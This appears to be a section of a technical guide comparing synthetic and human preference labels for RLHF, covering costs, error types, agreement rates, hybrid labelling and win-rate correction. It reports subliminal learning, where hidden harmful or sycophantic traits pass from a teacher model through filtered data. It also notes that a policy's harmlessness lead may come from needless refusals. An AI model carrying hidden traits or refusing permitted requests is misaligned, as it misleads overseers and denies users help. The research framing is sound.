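A teacher model can pass on its errors through the responses a student model trains on. Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a preference can also pass through data that never mentions it. They told a GPT-4.1 nano model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and kept only numbers in the expected format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned copy said owls more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% for the original model.

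Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers trained a teacher model to misbehave, had it write step-by-step solutions to maths problems, and removed solutions that were wrong or showed any sign of misbehaviour. Student models trained on the rest gave harmful or hostile responses to unrelated open-ended questions almost 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

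The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a starting point. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano didn't pass its preferences to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically. If both models start from the same parameters and the teacher then moves a small step away, training the student to imitate the teacher on any inputs moves the student in the same general direction, or at least not in the opposite one. The signal would then be in patterns specific to that model, which explains why neither a reader nor a filter could find it.

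These tests used supervised fine-tuning, a single strong trait and unusually artificial data, so they don't show how much of a trait passes through preference pairs. But the required conditions are common in RLHF, because on-policy responses by definition come from a version of the same model. If that version has become sycophantic, removing flattering responses may not be enough to stop the next version from inheriting the trait.

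Using a teacher with a different starting point prevents the hidden transfer of traits, but *More is Less* found that on-policy pairs were the safest to train on. The team can keep using on-policy pairs if it first tests the model that writes them for unwanted traits.

### Early signs and countermeasures

These failures show up in different measurements, and most don't show up in the judge's average score:

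| Failure | Early sign | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Model collapse over several rounds | Error on held-back human text rises, or rare topics vanish from the output | Keep the human data and earlier rounds in every training set, and limit the number of rounds |
| Drift towards the judge's beliefs | The judge's scores rise while people see no improvement | Check each round with people, and stop or replace the judge when the two diverge |
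| Variety lost in preference training | Responses to the same prompt grow more alike, even in the first round | Strengthen the drift penalty, or keep entropy from falling |
| Similarity across models | Responses from different generators fall into the same few groups | Drop generators that add nothing, and collect some responses from people |
| Preference leakage | The policy's win rate is higher under a related judge than under an unrelated one | Use a judge unrelated to the generator, and confirm important results with people |
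| Subliminal learning | The policy changes on questions unrelated to its training data | Test the teacher for unwanted traits, or use one with a different starting point |

To track variety, the team could hold out 100 varied prompts from all training and sample ten responses to each before training and after every round. If the average Vendi score for ten responses drops from 5 to 2.5, the policy has lost about half its effective variety. A drop in the first round suggests that preference training is responsible, since the loop has hardly begun. If the score holds steady at first and then falls from round to round, the recycled data are a more likely cause. A run without the latest synthetic pairs would help confirm this.

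The team should also read some of the responses that were scored. Ten packing lists for the same trip ought to look alike, so a lower score on them may only mean that the policy has stopped making mistakes. If ten metaphors about time are nearly identical, it is clearer that the policy has lost useful variety.

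## How synthetic labels compare with fresh human labels

Several countermeasures against these failures depend on people checking the judge. A human label costs at least a hundred times as much as one from the judge, so the hypothetical team needs to know what it would gain by paying for human labels.

### What a label costs

Lambert puts the price of a human preference label in 2026 at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. A label from a strong model costs less than $0.01. The team's $5,000 would buy between 500 and 5,000 human labels, or more than 500,000 model labels.

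The price gap between synthetic and human labels used to be smaller. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that GPT-4 could compare two summaries of an online post, in both orders, for $0.06, while a person would cost $0.67. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) collected about 120,000 GPT-4 labels for around $700, or $0.006 each. That sum also covered generating one response in each pair with a cheaper model. The other response came from an existing data set.

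None of these prices includes the work of arranging the labelling. A team buying human labels has to find a vendor and agree on detailed instructions, and Lambert adds that it may have to book labellers for maths or coding weeks ahead. If the training code isn't ready when the batches arrive, the data can be out of date before anyone uses it. Some labels are also ties, which *ResponseRank* (2025) discarded. They made up 26% of the annotations it took from MultiPref, a public set of human preferences. At that rate, labels priced at $1 each cost about $1.35 per usable preference.

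A judge also has fixed costs, because somebody has to write its instructions and check its verdicts. Suppose the team checks the judge by having three people each label the same 300 pairs at $1 per label. That costs $900, or 93 cents for each of the 970 planning prompts. Having the same people label all 970 pairs would cost $2,910, so the checked judge is about three times cheaper rather than a hundred times cheaper. Spread over 120,000 labels, the same check would add less than a cent to each.

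### Random and systematic error

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have more random error and AI labels have more systematic error. Misreading a response is a random error, which the next labeller probably won't repeat, while always preferring the longer response is a systematic error.

Suppose three people each have a 75% chance of picking the better response, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that the majority is right is

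0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

A majority vote of five people would be right 90% of the time, and a vote of nine 95%. Now suppose a judge is right on 80% of pairs and makes the same mistake every time it sees one of the other 20%. One call to the judge is more accurate than one person but less accurate than a majority vote of three, and a thousand calls would still be right on only 80% of pairs.

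The team doesn't need several labels for every pair to reduce random error, because the reward model learns from many pairs at once. Suppose 90% of careful readers would prefer response A to response B, but a quarter of all labels are flipped at random. Then 70% of the labels favour A. The score gap that best fits the labels shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85, but A still scores higher. With this much noise, the team needs at least four times as many labels to measure a preference equally precisely.

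More labels from an AI judge don't remove its systematic errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers one response with the probability that a model does. As the data grow, the reward model gets closer to the judge's preferences, including its mistakes.

Lee and colleagues tried to improve their judge by having it write 16 explanations of each choice between two summaries, with some randomness, and averaging the resulting preferences. The judge's agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on the amount of randomness. The researchers suspect that random sampling produced worse explanations. Using 16 explanations instead of four changed the results by at most 0.4 points.

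Combining different model judges may not improve agreement with human experts. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of three experts on 75.3% of comparisons between research plans, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 73.9%. A majority vote of three model judges agreed with the experts only 69.2% of the time. The drop could be due to a weak third judge, or to chance, since the test used 100 samples.

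People's errors aren't fully independent either. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, but only 30% of the time on the tenth, where a flattering response misleads most of them. Each rater is right 75% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right 86% of the time, instead of the 90% expected if their errors were independent. On the misleading pairs, the majority is right only 16% of the time, less often than a single rater, because voting amplifies whatever most raters believe.

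### How often people and judges agree

Agreement between synthetic and human labels depends heavily on the task. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had people and a judge decide whether responses violated a stated rule, which depends little on taste. *TaP* (2025) used ordinary pairs of responses to a prompt. Other papers used harder comparisons, such as dialogue for dementia care in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), the persuasiveness of arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) and research ideas in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026).

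| Task | Between people | Between judge and people | Between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule violations (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 88.9% | 86.7% | – |
| Chat responses (*TaP*) | Nearly 80% | About 80–90% | Over 90% |
| Summaries (Lee and colleagues) | 73–77% | 78.0% | – |
| Dementia care (*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*) | κ = 0.52 | 81.3%, with majority | – |
| Persuasiveness (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | 56.0% | 72.0%, with majority | – |
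| Research ideas (*Distill, Debate, Discover*) | 44.0% | 63.7% and 65.0% | 82.0% |

The κ for dementia care is agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1. The figures for research ideas are low partly because raters could also choose a tie. People and judges rarely picked opposite winners.

On most of these tasks, the judge agreed with people at least as often as people agreed with one another. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found much the same when it repeated 14 studies in which people had classified texts. On the seven tasks where people agreed more, their agreement with one another averaged 0.61 on a scale like κ, and every model but the oldest agreed with people at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, agreement among people averaged 0.28, and the models' agreement with people was between 0.29 and 0.44. When a judge's agreement with people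 is low, the reason may therefore be more that the task is hard than that the judge is bad.

Some of these comparisons favor the judge. Lee and colleagues tested theirs only on summaries where people had been confident of their choice, while the 73–77% for people is an estimate for the whole data set. Other studies compare the judge's verdict with a majority vote, which is easier to match than one person's opinion. But that advantage doesn't fully explain the result on persuasiveness. If two people agree 56% of the time, the average person can match the majority of even a very large panel at most about 67% of the time, and the judge matched the majority 72% of the time.

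Agreement rates between individual labelers also don't show whether errors are random or systematic. Two people who are each right 75% of the time, with independent errors, will agree on 62.5% of pairs. A judge that always gets the same quarter of pairs wrong will agree with either person at the same rate. The difference appears only when the team compares the majority votes of groups. Two separate panels of three people would agree 74% of the time, but three calls to this judge would agree with a panel only 67% of the time.

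Judges may agree closely with each other because they have less random error than people, or because they share the same mistakes. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) avoided some of this ambiguity by using human scores with very little noise. Nine people scored 300 responses, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. Random human error is therefore unlikely to explain large differences between a judge's scores and theirs.

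Human preferences also depend on how researchers ask for them. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators either scored two responses separately or chose between them directly. The two methods gave conflicting results for 60% of comparisons, whether the annotators were people or models. An agreement rate measured with one method may not apply to labels collected with the other.

### Policies trained on each kind of label

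Lee and colleagues made the best-known direct comparison. They took existing pairs of responses that people had labelled, had a large PaLM 2 model label the same pairs, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. They then trained a small PaLM 2 policy against each reward model. People ranked the policies' responses without ties, with three raters for each set, so the model that supplied the training labels did not grade the results. The figures in brackets are adjusted for length:

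| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI-labelled policy preferred to starting model | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human-labelled policy preferred to starting model | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI-labelled policy preferred to human-labelled policy | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |
| Accuracy of AI-labelled reward model | 74.2% | 67.8% |
| Accuracy of human-labelled reward model | 79.3% | 76.0% |

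People liked the policies trained with AI labels and human labels equally, even though the reward models trained on human labels were 5 to 8 points better at predicting people's choices. In a third test, people judged 88% of the AI-labelled policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-labelled policy and 64% for the starting model. That measure doesn't penalise needless refusals, so part of the AI-labelled policy's lead may come from excessive caution.

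The design has a small flaw. Lee and colleagues chose the final version of each policy partly by having a model compare each version's responses with the starting model's. Both policies were selected this way, but the method could have favoured versions that write in a style models rate highly.

It is also unclear how sensitive the test was to label quality. When the researchers replaced the large judge with a small one, its agreement with people on summaries fell from 78.0% to 62.7%. People still preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 68% of the time, or 59% after adjusting for length, which matched the large judge's length-adjusted result. But when the researchers improved the large judge's instructions, raising its agreement from 76.1% to 78.0%, people preferred the new policy to the old one 59% of the time. It is odd that the 2-point difference in agreement seemed to matter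 more than the 15-point one, but chance differences between training runs could account for both results.

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) questioned how much AI labels had contributed to the success of open models. They compared having a strong model such as GPT-4 choose between responses with having it write responses for the policy to imitate. They didn't test human labels.

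The usual method was supervised training on GPT-3.5's responses, followed by training on GPT-4's preferences. This raised most policies' win rates by more than 10 points over supervised training alone. But supervised training alone on GPT-4's responses did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 also wrote the initial responses, training on its preferences added little or nothing.

The model that supplied the preferences also judged the final models, using the same instructions. That should have favoured the policies trained on its preferences, so their failure to win is more convincing. Sharma and colleagues warn against applying the result to human feedback, because people find it easier to choose between good answers than to write them. But the result suggests that some of the gains credited to AI labels in this period came from correcting for a weak teacher.

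Newer direct comparisons are scarce. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared label quality but did not train a policy on each kind of label. It reports agreement rates for two groups of tasks, apparently objective and subjective. Labels from models alone reached 75% and 63%, while labels from people working without models reached 81% and 76%. Combining the two did better still. *Hybrid Preferences*, by Miranda, Wang and colleagues, also got better labels by sending some pairs to people and the rest to a model.

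The choice of final judge still affects the measured win rate. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had both model judges and people compare a trained policy with its starting model. By majority vote, the trained policy won 63.3% of comparisons and lost 13.3% according to the model judges, and won 50.7% and lost 8.7% according to the people, who declared far more ties. Excluding ties, it won 83% of comparisons according to the model judges and 85% according to the people. The human test was small and used non-experts, but it shows that a gap in win rates between people and model judges can come from how each treats close calls.

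### What fresh human labels add

A judge model has only the information in its training data and the team's instructions. If a new tram line makes a plan for a day out much easier, a local resident will know before that information reaches the judge. Tastes also change. A phrase that sounded friendly in an early chatbot may irritate people who have now read it many times, but it will still be rated highly in older labels.

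Experts can catch mistakes that look right to other people and to models. Half of MultiPref's labels come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject. Lee and colleagues report favourable results for AI labels but still recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment. Experts are expensive, but ordinary raters are not an adequate substitute, since someone who can't follow a proof, for example, will probably judge it by its confident tone and layout.

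People also disagree for good reasons. Suppose half of a team's users come from a group in which 80% prefer blunt criticism of their writing, and half from a group in which 30% do. Across all users, the split is 55 to 45. If every rater comes from the first group, the reward model's training data will show a split of 80 to 20, and the score gap that best fits the data rises from 0.2 to 1.4. Training can then turn this preference into a near-certainty, as with the metaphors about rivers.

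Most preference data sets can't be used to study such differences because they don't record who made each choice. PRISM and Community Alignment were built for this purpose and contain preferences from people in several countries. They are valuable because they preserve these differences, which a team would lose by reducing the data to one majority label per pair.

A judge told to answer as a member of a particular group may do so badly. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) compared Llama 2's labels in various roles with those of real annotators. Some roles matched no annotator. In one test, the role of a Muslim migrant man matched two annotators with a Western background instead of the three from the Muslim or migrant group. Llama 2 is an old model and six annotators are very few, but a team shouldn't assume that describing a group to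 the judge reproduces that group's preferences.

Finally, people can check the result independently of the judge that supplied the labels. People have blind spots too, but they are less likely to have the same ones as the judge.

### Where human labels go wrong

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the success of AI feedback to its consistency, which avoids the noise, fatigue and disagreement of crowdsourced labels. Comparing long responses is tiring, and fatigue can cause systematic error as well as random noise if many tired raters stop reading closely and choose whichever response looks more thorough.

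People tend to favour longer responses even when they aren't tired, which may partly explain why adjusting for length cut the human-labelled policy's win rate on summaries by 12 points. Lambert adds that the opening of a response can influence the choice too much, and that people often reward flattery. He asks whether the person who wrote a prompt should also label the responses, since people may be especially receptive to praise for their own ideas.

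Many data sets also come from a small pool of raters. About 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT's data, so each would have ranked the responses to roughly 800 prompts if they had shared the work equally. MultiPref's 227 raters gave an average of 184 labels each. One person's dislike of exclamation marks can therefore appear in hundreds of labels, and getting more labels from the same people won't correct this.

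It is hard to tell whether a rater is making an effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains that there is often no correct answer to check against, because people can legitimately prefer different responses. The quality of the final model also provides very little information about any one rater, because it emerges much later and depends on everybody's labels.

Raters may also use AI. A person paid for each comparison can earn more by pasting both responses into a chatbot and copying its choice. The team then pays at least $1 for a label worth less than a cent, and records it as human. If two of the three raters on a pair use the same chatbot and get the same answer, the majority label is the chatbot's. Banning chatbots may not prevent this, since raters only mark A or B and leave no writing to inspect. A rater who agrees with a well-known model far more often than with other people, or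 who finishes long comparisons in a few seconds, deserves a closer look.

### Why laboratories still pay for human data

Lambert writes that academic studies often find AI preferences work about as well as human ones, but that the leading laboratories treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

The academic comparisons may understate what good human data can do. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with all its human preference data and collection methods, so outside researchers usually rely on older public sets. Lee and colleagues used labels collected in earlier projects, on responses from models other than the policies they were training. A laboratory, by contrast, can commission labels on its latest model's responses and change the instructions each week. Most early studies also tested little beyond chat, where a judge is already fairly reliable.

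Leading laboratories also have different needs. The developer of the strongest model can't improve it by copying the preferences of a better one, as a small developer can. Rivals can buy labels from the same commercial judge but would find it hard to reproduce a private set of expert labels. Human data might also give finer control over how a model behaves in a product, though Lambert points out that nobody has studied this publicly. Price matters less to these laboratories, since a company that spends billions on computing could afford a million labels at $1 each, which would be far beyond the hypothetical team's budget.

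None of this proves the spending is worthwhile. NVIDIA mixes human preferences with AI feedback, but its published recipes don't isolate the contribution of the human labels. Laboratories may keep buying human labels partly out of caution, since the harm from leaving them out is hard to measure. Lambert himself thinks millions of dollars' worth of human data probably never reach a final model, and he advises newcomers to try AI feedback first.

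## Spending a small human budget and testing the result

Even if the hypothetical team takes Lambert's advice and starts with AI feedback, it needs people to find out whether that feedback is any good. At $1 for a human label and $0.01 for an AI label, it could divide its $5,000 like this:

| Use | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A test set that never enters training | 1,000 human | $1,000 |
| Calibrating the judge | 500 human | $500 |
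| Pairs the judge is unsure of or probably gets wrong | 3,000 human | $3,000 |
| Everything else | 50,000 AI | $500 |

The team uses half of the test labels to test reward models on 500 fixed pairs of responses to logged prompts. It saves the other half until after training, when people can compare the old policy's responses with the new one's.

One label per test pair is enough. If a quarter of labels are wrong at random, a reward model whose true accuracy improves from 70% to 80% will have a measured improvement from 60% to 65%. Taking the majority of three labels would increase the measured improvement from 5 points to about 7, but the same money would cover only 167 pairs, and the extra sampling error would outweigh the benefit.

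For calibration, people label a random sample of the pairs that the judge will label for training. Comparing their labels with the judge's shows how often the two agree and on which kinds of prompt they disagree.

The AI labels cover 15,000 new pairs in planning, writing and the other gaps, plus 10,000 comparisons between finished policies, all judged in both orders. If the order changes the verdict on 20% of the new pairs, as in the earlier example, people judge those 3,000 pairs. The $500 doesn't include the computing cost of generating the responses.

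Human labels can also help the judge assess responses in a new area. If the team's users start asking legal questions, a few dozen human-labelled pairs can show the judge what a good legal response looks like. The budget doesn't list this use separately because the labels for hard pairs can serve both purposes.

### Using human labels to guide a judge

*Skywork-Reward-V2* applies this idea to 40 million public preference pairs. Its developers train a reward model on AI labels and test it on pairs that people have checked. For each checked pair, a program retrieves similar unchecked ones, and more of them if the reward model did badly. It retrieves eight if the reward model preferred the wrong response. If the reward model gave the right response a probability p above 0.5, the program retrieves 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so a probability of 0.6 gives four pairs and 0.9 gives one. Several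 language models then label the retrieved pairs, with up to eight similar human-checked pairs as examples in their instructions.

After eight rounds of this, reward models and language models filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help, and 26 million pairs were left. In an early version, a reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on only 290,000 curated pairs beat the best previous open one, which had 70 billion. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set had barely improved results.

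The developers also tested the parts of one round separately. Filtering new pairs with AI labels alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human labels raised it by 2.3 points. The score was 0.9 points higher when the language models were shown human-checked examples than when they labeled without examples.

The people who produced those labels had a lot of help. In a separate test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when annotators also had a description of what a good response needed, and 74.2 when they could check facts and code with search engines and language models. The same annotators labelled a different subset of the data in each condition, and models trained on those subsets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the smallest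 gain may not be real. The largest gain suggests that the team should work on its instructions before paying for labels.

Careful labelling needn't be expensive. Each pair took between 10 seconds and five minutes to label and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70, though some annotators were unpaid authors.

The scale is harder to copy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* puts the number of fully human-checked pairs below 500,000. At the reported rate of 2,000–3,000 labels a week for about nine months, the total is probably nearer 100,000, which is still more than 20 times what the invented team can buy. The paper's budget advice also needs checking, because its $50,000 example spends the whole sum on 50,000 human labels at $0.50 and 500,000 AI labels at $0.05, leaving nothing for the several million cheaper labels it then adds.

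### Finding the judge's mistakes

Swapping the order of two responses won't reveal every mistake, because a judge can be wrong in both orders. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to find suspect labels. They had GPT-4o label every pair, trained the reward model on those labels, and ranked the pairs by how far the score for the chosen response exceeded the score for the rejected one. Labels near the top of the ranking fit the pattern of the others. Near the bottom, the reward model gives a higher score to the response GPT-4o rejected, so either GPT-4o or the reward model is probably wrong.

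The method automatically flips the labels at the very bottom and sends pairs from just above them to people. It then trains the next reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and the AI labels that look most reliable, and repeats the cycle.

People labelled only 6% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, the set of chatbot dialogues, and 7% of those in TL;DR, the set of summaries. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs reached 89.6% and 88.0%, compared with 74.7% and 78.8% for GPT-4o's labels. The researchers also trained policies with DPO. The table gives each policy's win rate against its starting model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge:

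| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on suspect pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers collected no new human labels. They used the data sets' own labels, after training a reward model on them and flipping those that contradicted its predictions, 25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. The resulting labels were unusually easy for a reward model to learn. In real data, people may also disagree about the suspect pairs.

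An experiment that started with GPT-4o mini's labels is more useful to a small team. On HH-RLHF, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Adding the same number of human labels without repeating them or setting aside doubtful AI labels produced an accuracy of only 75.8%, about the same as using no human labels (75.7%). The invented team's 3,000 human labels could likewise have little effect when mixed with 12,000 AI labels unless the team gives them extra weight.

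Miranda and colleagues' *Hybrid Preferences* also divides the work pair by pair. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes a method that escalates a comparison when the judge's confidence is low and aims for a guaranteed rate of agreement with people. The calibration labels can set the threshold for escalation. If the judge agrees with people on 90% of pairs that it scores at least 2 points apart but on only 60% of the rest, the closer pairs should go to people first.

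### Choosing which responses people compare

The team can also get more from each label by choosing the two responses carefully. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, sampled up to 128 responses to each prompt but labelled only two. Their method, AEPO, picks the two with the highest value of

q₁ + q₂ − λu

where q₁ and q₂ are each response's average similarity to all the other samples, u is the similarity of the two to each other, and λ sets how much variety counts. The average similarity serves as a rough measure of quality, since a response that resembles many others is unlikely to be a freak. Suppose responses A and B both have an average similarity of 0.7 and are 0.9 similar to each other, while C averages 0.55 and is 0.4 similar to A. With λ = 1, A and B together score 0.5 and A and C score 0.85, so AEPO picks A and C.

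On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, a policy trained on AEPO's pairs beat its starting model 60.3% of the time, compared with 57–58% for policies trained on random pairs. With λ set to 0, which ignores variety, the win rate was 55.3%. Labelling all 128 responses for one in every 64 prompts required the same number of labels as AEPO and gave a win rate of 52.9%.

These figures come from one reward model. Under a second one, AEPO's lead over random pairs was only about a point. A third reward model supplied all the labels, so no people took part. On a set of prompts about helpfulness, using fewer prompts and labelling eight responses to each also worked well.

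*REAL* (2024) likewise recommends labelling dissimilar responses, because people make fewer mistakes on them, and estimates that this could save up to 65% of annotators' work. This is compatible with sending people the hardest pairs, because a pair can be hard for a judge and easy for a person. The judge in the York example missed the steps up to the medieval walls, which anyone who has pushed a wheelchair would notice. Nearly identical responses are hard for both people and judges to compare, and probably not worth paying someone to label.

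### When to change the split

The team should buy the calibration labels before committing the $3,000. If the judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another, fewer hard pairs need human labels, and the money is better spent on testing. If most of the disagreements concern one issue, such as accessibility, adding a sentence to the judge's instructions may fix them at no cost. The team would then need new pairs to test the change, since it wrote the sentence with the old ones in mind. It would also need new pairs if it used calibration pairs as examples in the instructions.

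If the work needs experts at $5 per label, the $4,500 for human labels buys only 900. It would be sensible to keep at least half of those for testing, because a few hundred labels can still reveal a bad policy but are unlikely to fix a large training set. A team that has no data in a subject and doesn't trust the judge there should spend more on seed examples than on testing.

### Correcting the judge's win rate

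Suppose that after training, the judge compares the new policy with the old one on 9,500 logged prompts and picks the new one 58% of the time. On another 500 prompts, drawn at random from the same logs, the judge picks the new policy 57% of the time and people pick it 52% of the time. The judge's win rate is 5 points too high on those 500 prompts, so the corrected win rate is 58 − 5 = 53%.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference (PPI). As *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains, the human labels measure the judge's systematic error, and the many AI labels reduce the random error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance, which in this example is

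0.58 × 0.42 / 9,500 + (D − 0.05²) / 500

where D is the share of the 500 prompts on which the judge and people disagree. If D is 25%, the 95% margin of error is 4.5 percentage points. The true win rate could therefore be anywhere from about 48% to 58%, and the team can't be confident that the new policy is better at all.

With that much disagreement, the correction is no more precise than ignoring the judge. The 500 human labels by themselves give 52%, with a margin of 4.4 points. A refinement called PPI++, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends, gives the judge a weight between 0 and 1 according to how well it predicts people's choices. The estimate becomes

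52% + weight × (58% − 57%)

A weight of 1 gives the ordinary correction and a weight of 0 leaves the human labels alone. These are the margins of error for different rates of disagreement, using the best weight in each case:

| Judge and people disagree on | Human labels only | Ordinary correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±4.4 | ±2.9 | ±2.7 |
| 20% | ±4.4 | ±4.0 | ±3.5 |
| 25% | ±4.4 | ±4.5 | ±3.8 |

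More AI labels would hardly help, since almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 human labels. At 25% disagreement, the team would need about 800 human labels to reduce the margin to 3 points. With very few human labels, the method can do worse than using those labels alone, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* does not report a corrected figure when there are fewer than 15.

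*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a different correction and tests it on human votes from Chatbot Arena. The correction estimates how often the judge agrees with people, separately for cases where they prefer the new policy and cases where they don't. Suppose the judge picks the new policy in 210 of the 260 cases where people prefer it, and in 75 of the 240 where they don't. A 58% win rate from this judge then corrects to 54%. The two corrections differ by less than the margin of error, but the team should choose one before seeing the results.

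Either way, the shared prompts have to represent the rest. The 3,000 hard pairs are useless for this because the team picked pairs that the judge was likely to get wrong. *Metric Match* (2026) describes a more efficient alternative to uniform random sampling, which is to sample the items that add most to the uncertainty more often for human labeling and reweight them in the calculation. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) derives a similar rule that also accounts for the price of each label.

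The correction applies only to the two policies that people compared, because a policy trained on a different mix of data might get high scores from the judge for different reasons.

### Keeping paraphrases of test prompts out of training

Suppose the team pooled its 10,000 labelled prompts with their 36,500 paraphrases and put a random 10% in the test set. If a test prompt has five wordings, the chance that all four of the others are also in the test set is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Nearly every test prompt would therefore have another wording in the training set, with the same responses and label.

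The usual filters won't catch a paraphrased test prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, then checked again with runs as short as five. This catches copies, but the two wordings of the wool rug question share no two consecutive words. Qu and colleagues' back-translations showed that a paraphrase usually keeps the original's label, so a reward model that has memorized the paraphrase's label can answer the test item correctly without learning anything general.

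The remedy is to split the seed prompts into training and test sets before generating anything from them, and to keep all data derived from a seed in the same set as that seed. This includes paraphrases, edited responses and any new prompt generated using a test prompt as an example. Different users may also have asked the same question, so the team should first group the seeds by meaning and then assign each whole group to one set.

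The team has already set aside 500 labelled prompts to check whether rewording changes its reward model's preferences. If the team also removes the paraphrases of those prompts from training, 9,500 original pairs and about 34,700 paraphrases remain.

### Five training runs

To find out which additions help, the team can train the same starting model on five different sets:

| Run | Training data | What it tests |
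|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9,500 original pairs, once | The starting point |
| Repeated originals | The same pairs, repeated to make about 44,200 | Whether longer training is enough |
| Paraphrases only | 9,500 originals and 34,700 paraphrases | Whether new wording helps |
| New prompts only | 9,500 originals and 931 planning pairs | Whether better coverage helps |
| Human labels | 9,500 originals and 500 calibration pairs with people's labels | Whether the money would do more good spent on people |

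Without the second run, the team could credit paraphrases with a gain that came from training almost five times as long. But repetition can also damage a model, as InstructGPT's overfitting showed, and beating a damaged model is weak evidence that paraphrases help. The paraphrase run therefore has to beat both the baseline and the repeated originals. The last two runs are only 5–10% longer than the baseline, so they can be compared with it directly.

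To make the spending equal, the team has to count both the $20 or so for the judge's labels on the planning pairs and the $500 it paid to find out whether it could trust the judge, for a total of about $520. The $20 alone would buy only 20 human labels, far too few to show an effect. The calibration pairs already have human labels, so using them for the last run costs nothing extra.

Each run needs repeating two or three times with the data in a different order. If three baseline runs score up to 2 points apart, a 1-point gain from new prompts could easily be due to chance.

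The 500 test labels saved for policies can't cover every comparison either. Dividing them among the four alternatives to the baseline would give each 125 labels and a margin of error of almost 9 points. It makes more sense to choose a final candidate with two unrelated judges and save the human labels for testing it. The team may then discard a good run that both judges score too low, but it will know whether the policy it releases is better than the baseline.

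### Testing a reward model across wordings

A reward model should rank responses the same way when only the wording of a prompt changes, and change the ranking when the user wants something different. *RMGAP* tests both with 1,097 items. Each item has four responses, and each response is paired with a prompt that suits it, worded three ways. In one item, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a terse, formal response, while a request for an explanation to use at a safety workshop for teenagers calls for a casual, wordy one.

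The table gives results for two of the 24 reward models tested, followed by what two useless ones would score by simple arithmetic:

| Reward model | Right response beats another | Right response ranks first of four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| One that ranks at random | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
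| One that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |

The two real models are about equally accurate, but Qwen's ranking usually changes when somebody rephrases the request, which a team measuring only accuracy would miss. Measuring only consistency would be just as misleading. Two DPO-trained models gave the same ranking for all three wordings 56% and 59% of the time but put the right response first only 30–31% of the time.

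The consistency scores may be a little harsh. A reward model fails even if it only swaps the two worst responses, which would rarely matter in practice. *RMGAP* checked its paraphrases mainly by embedding similarity, and people inspected only a fifth of the items, so some paraphrases may have changed the prompt's meaning enough to justify a different ranking. Language models wrote the responses and the tailored prompts, and real users may express their preferences less clearly.

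### Why the policy needs its own test

*RMGAP* doesn't test whether a reward model that does well on its benchmark produces a better policy. Wen and colleagues studied that link for ordinary accuracy. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, treated each in turn as the true standard, and trained policies against the other nine. They measured how much of the possible improvement each policy achieved. For example, if the starting policy scores 2, a policy trained on the true standard scores 6, and one trained on a flawed reward model scores 5, the last policy gained three of the four possible points, or 75%.

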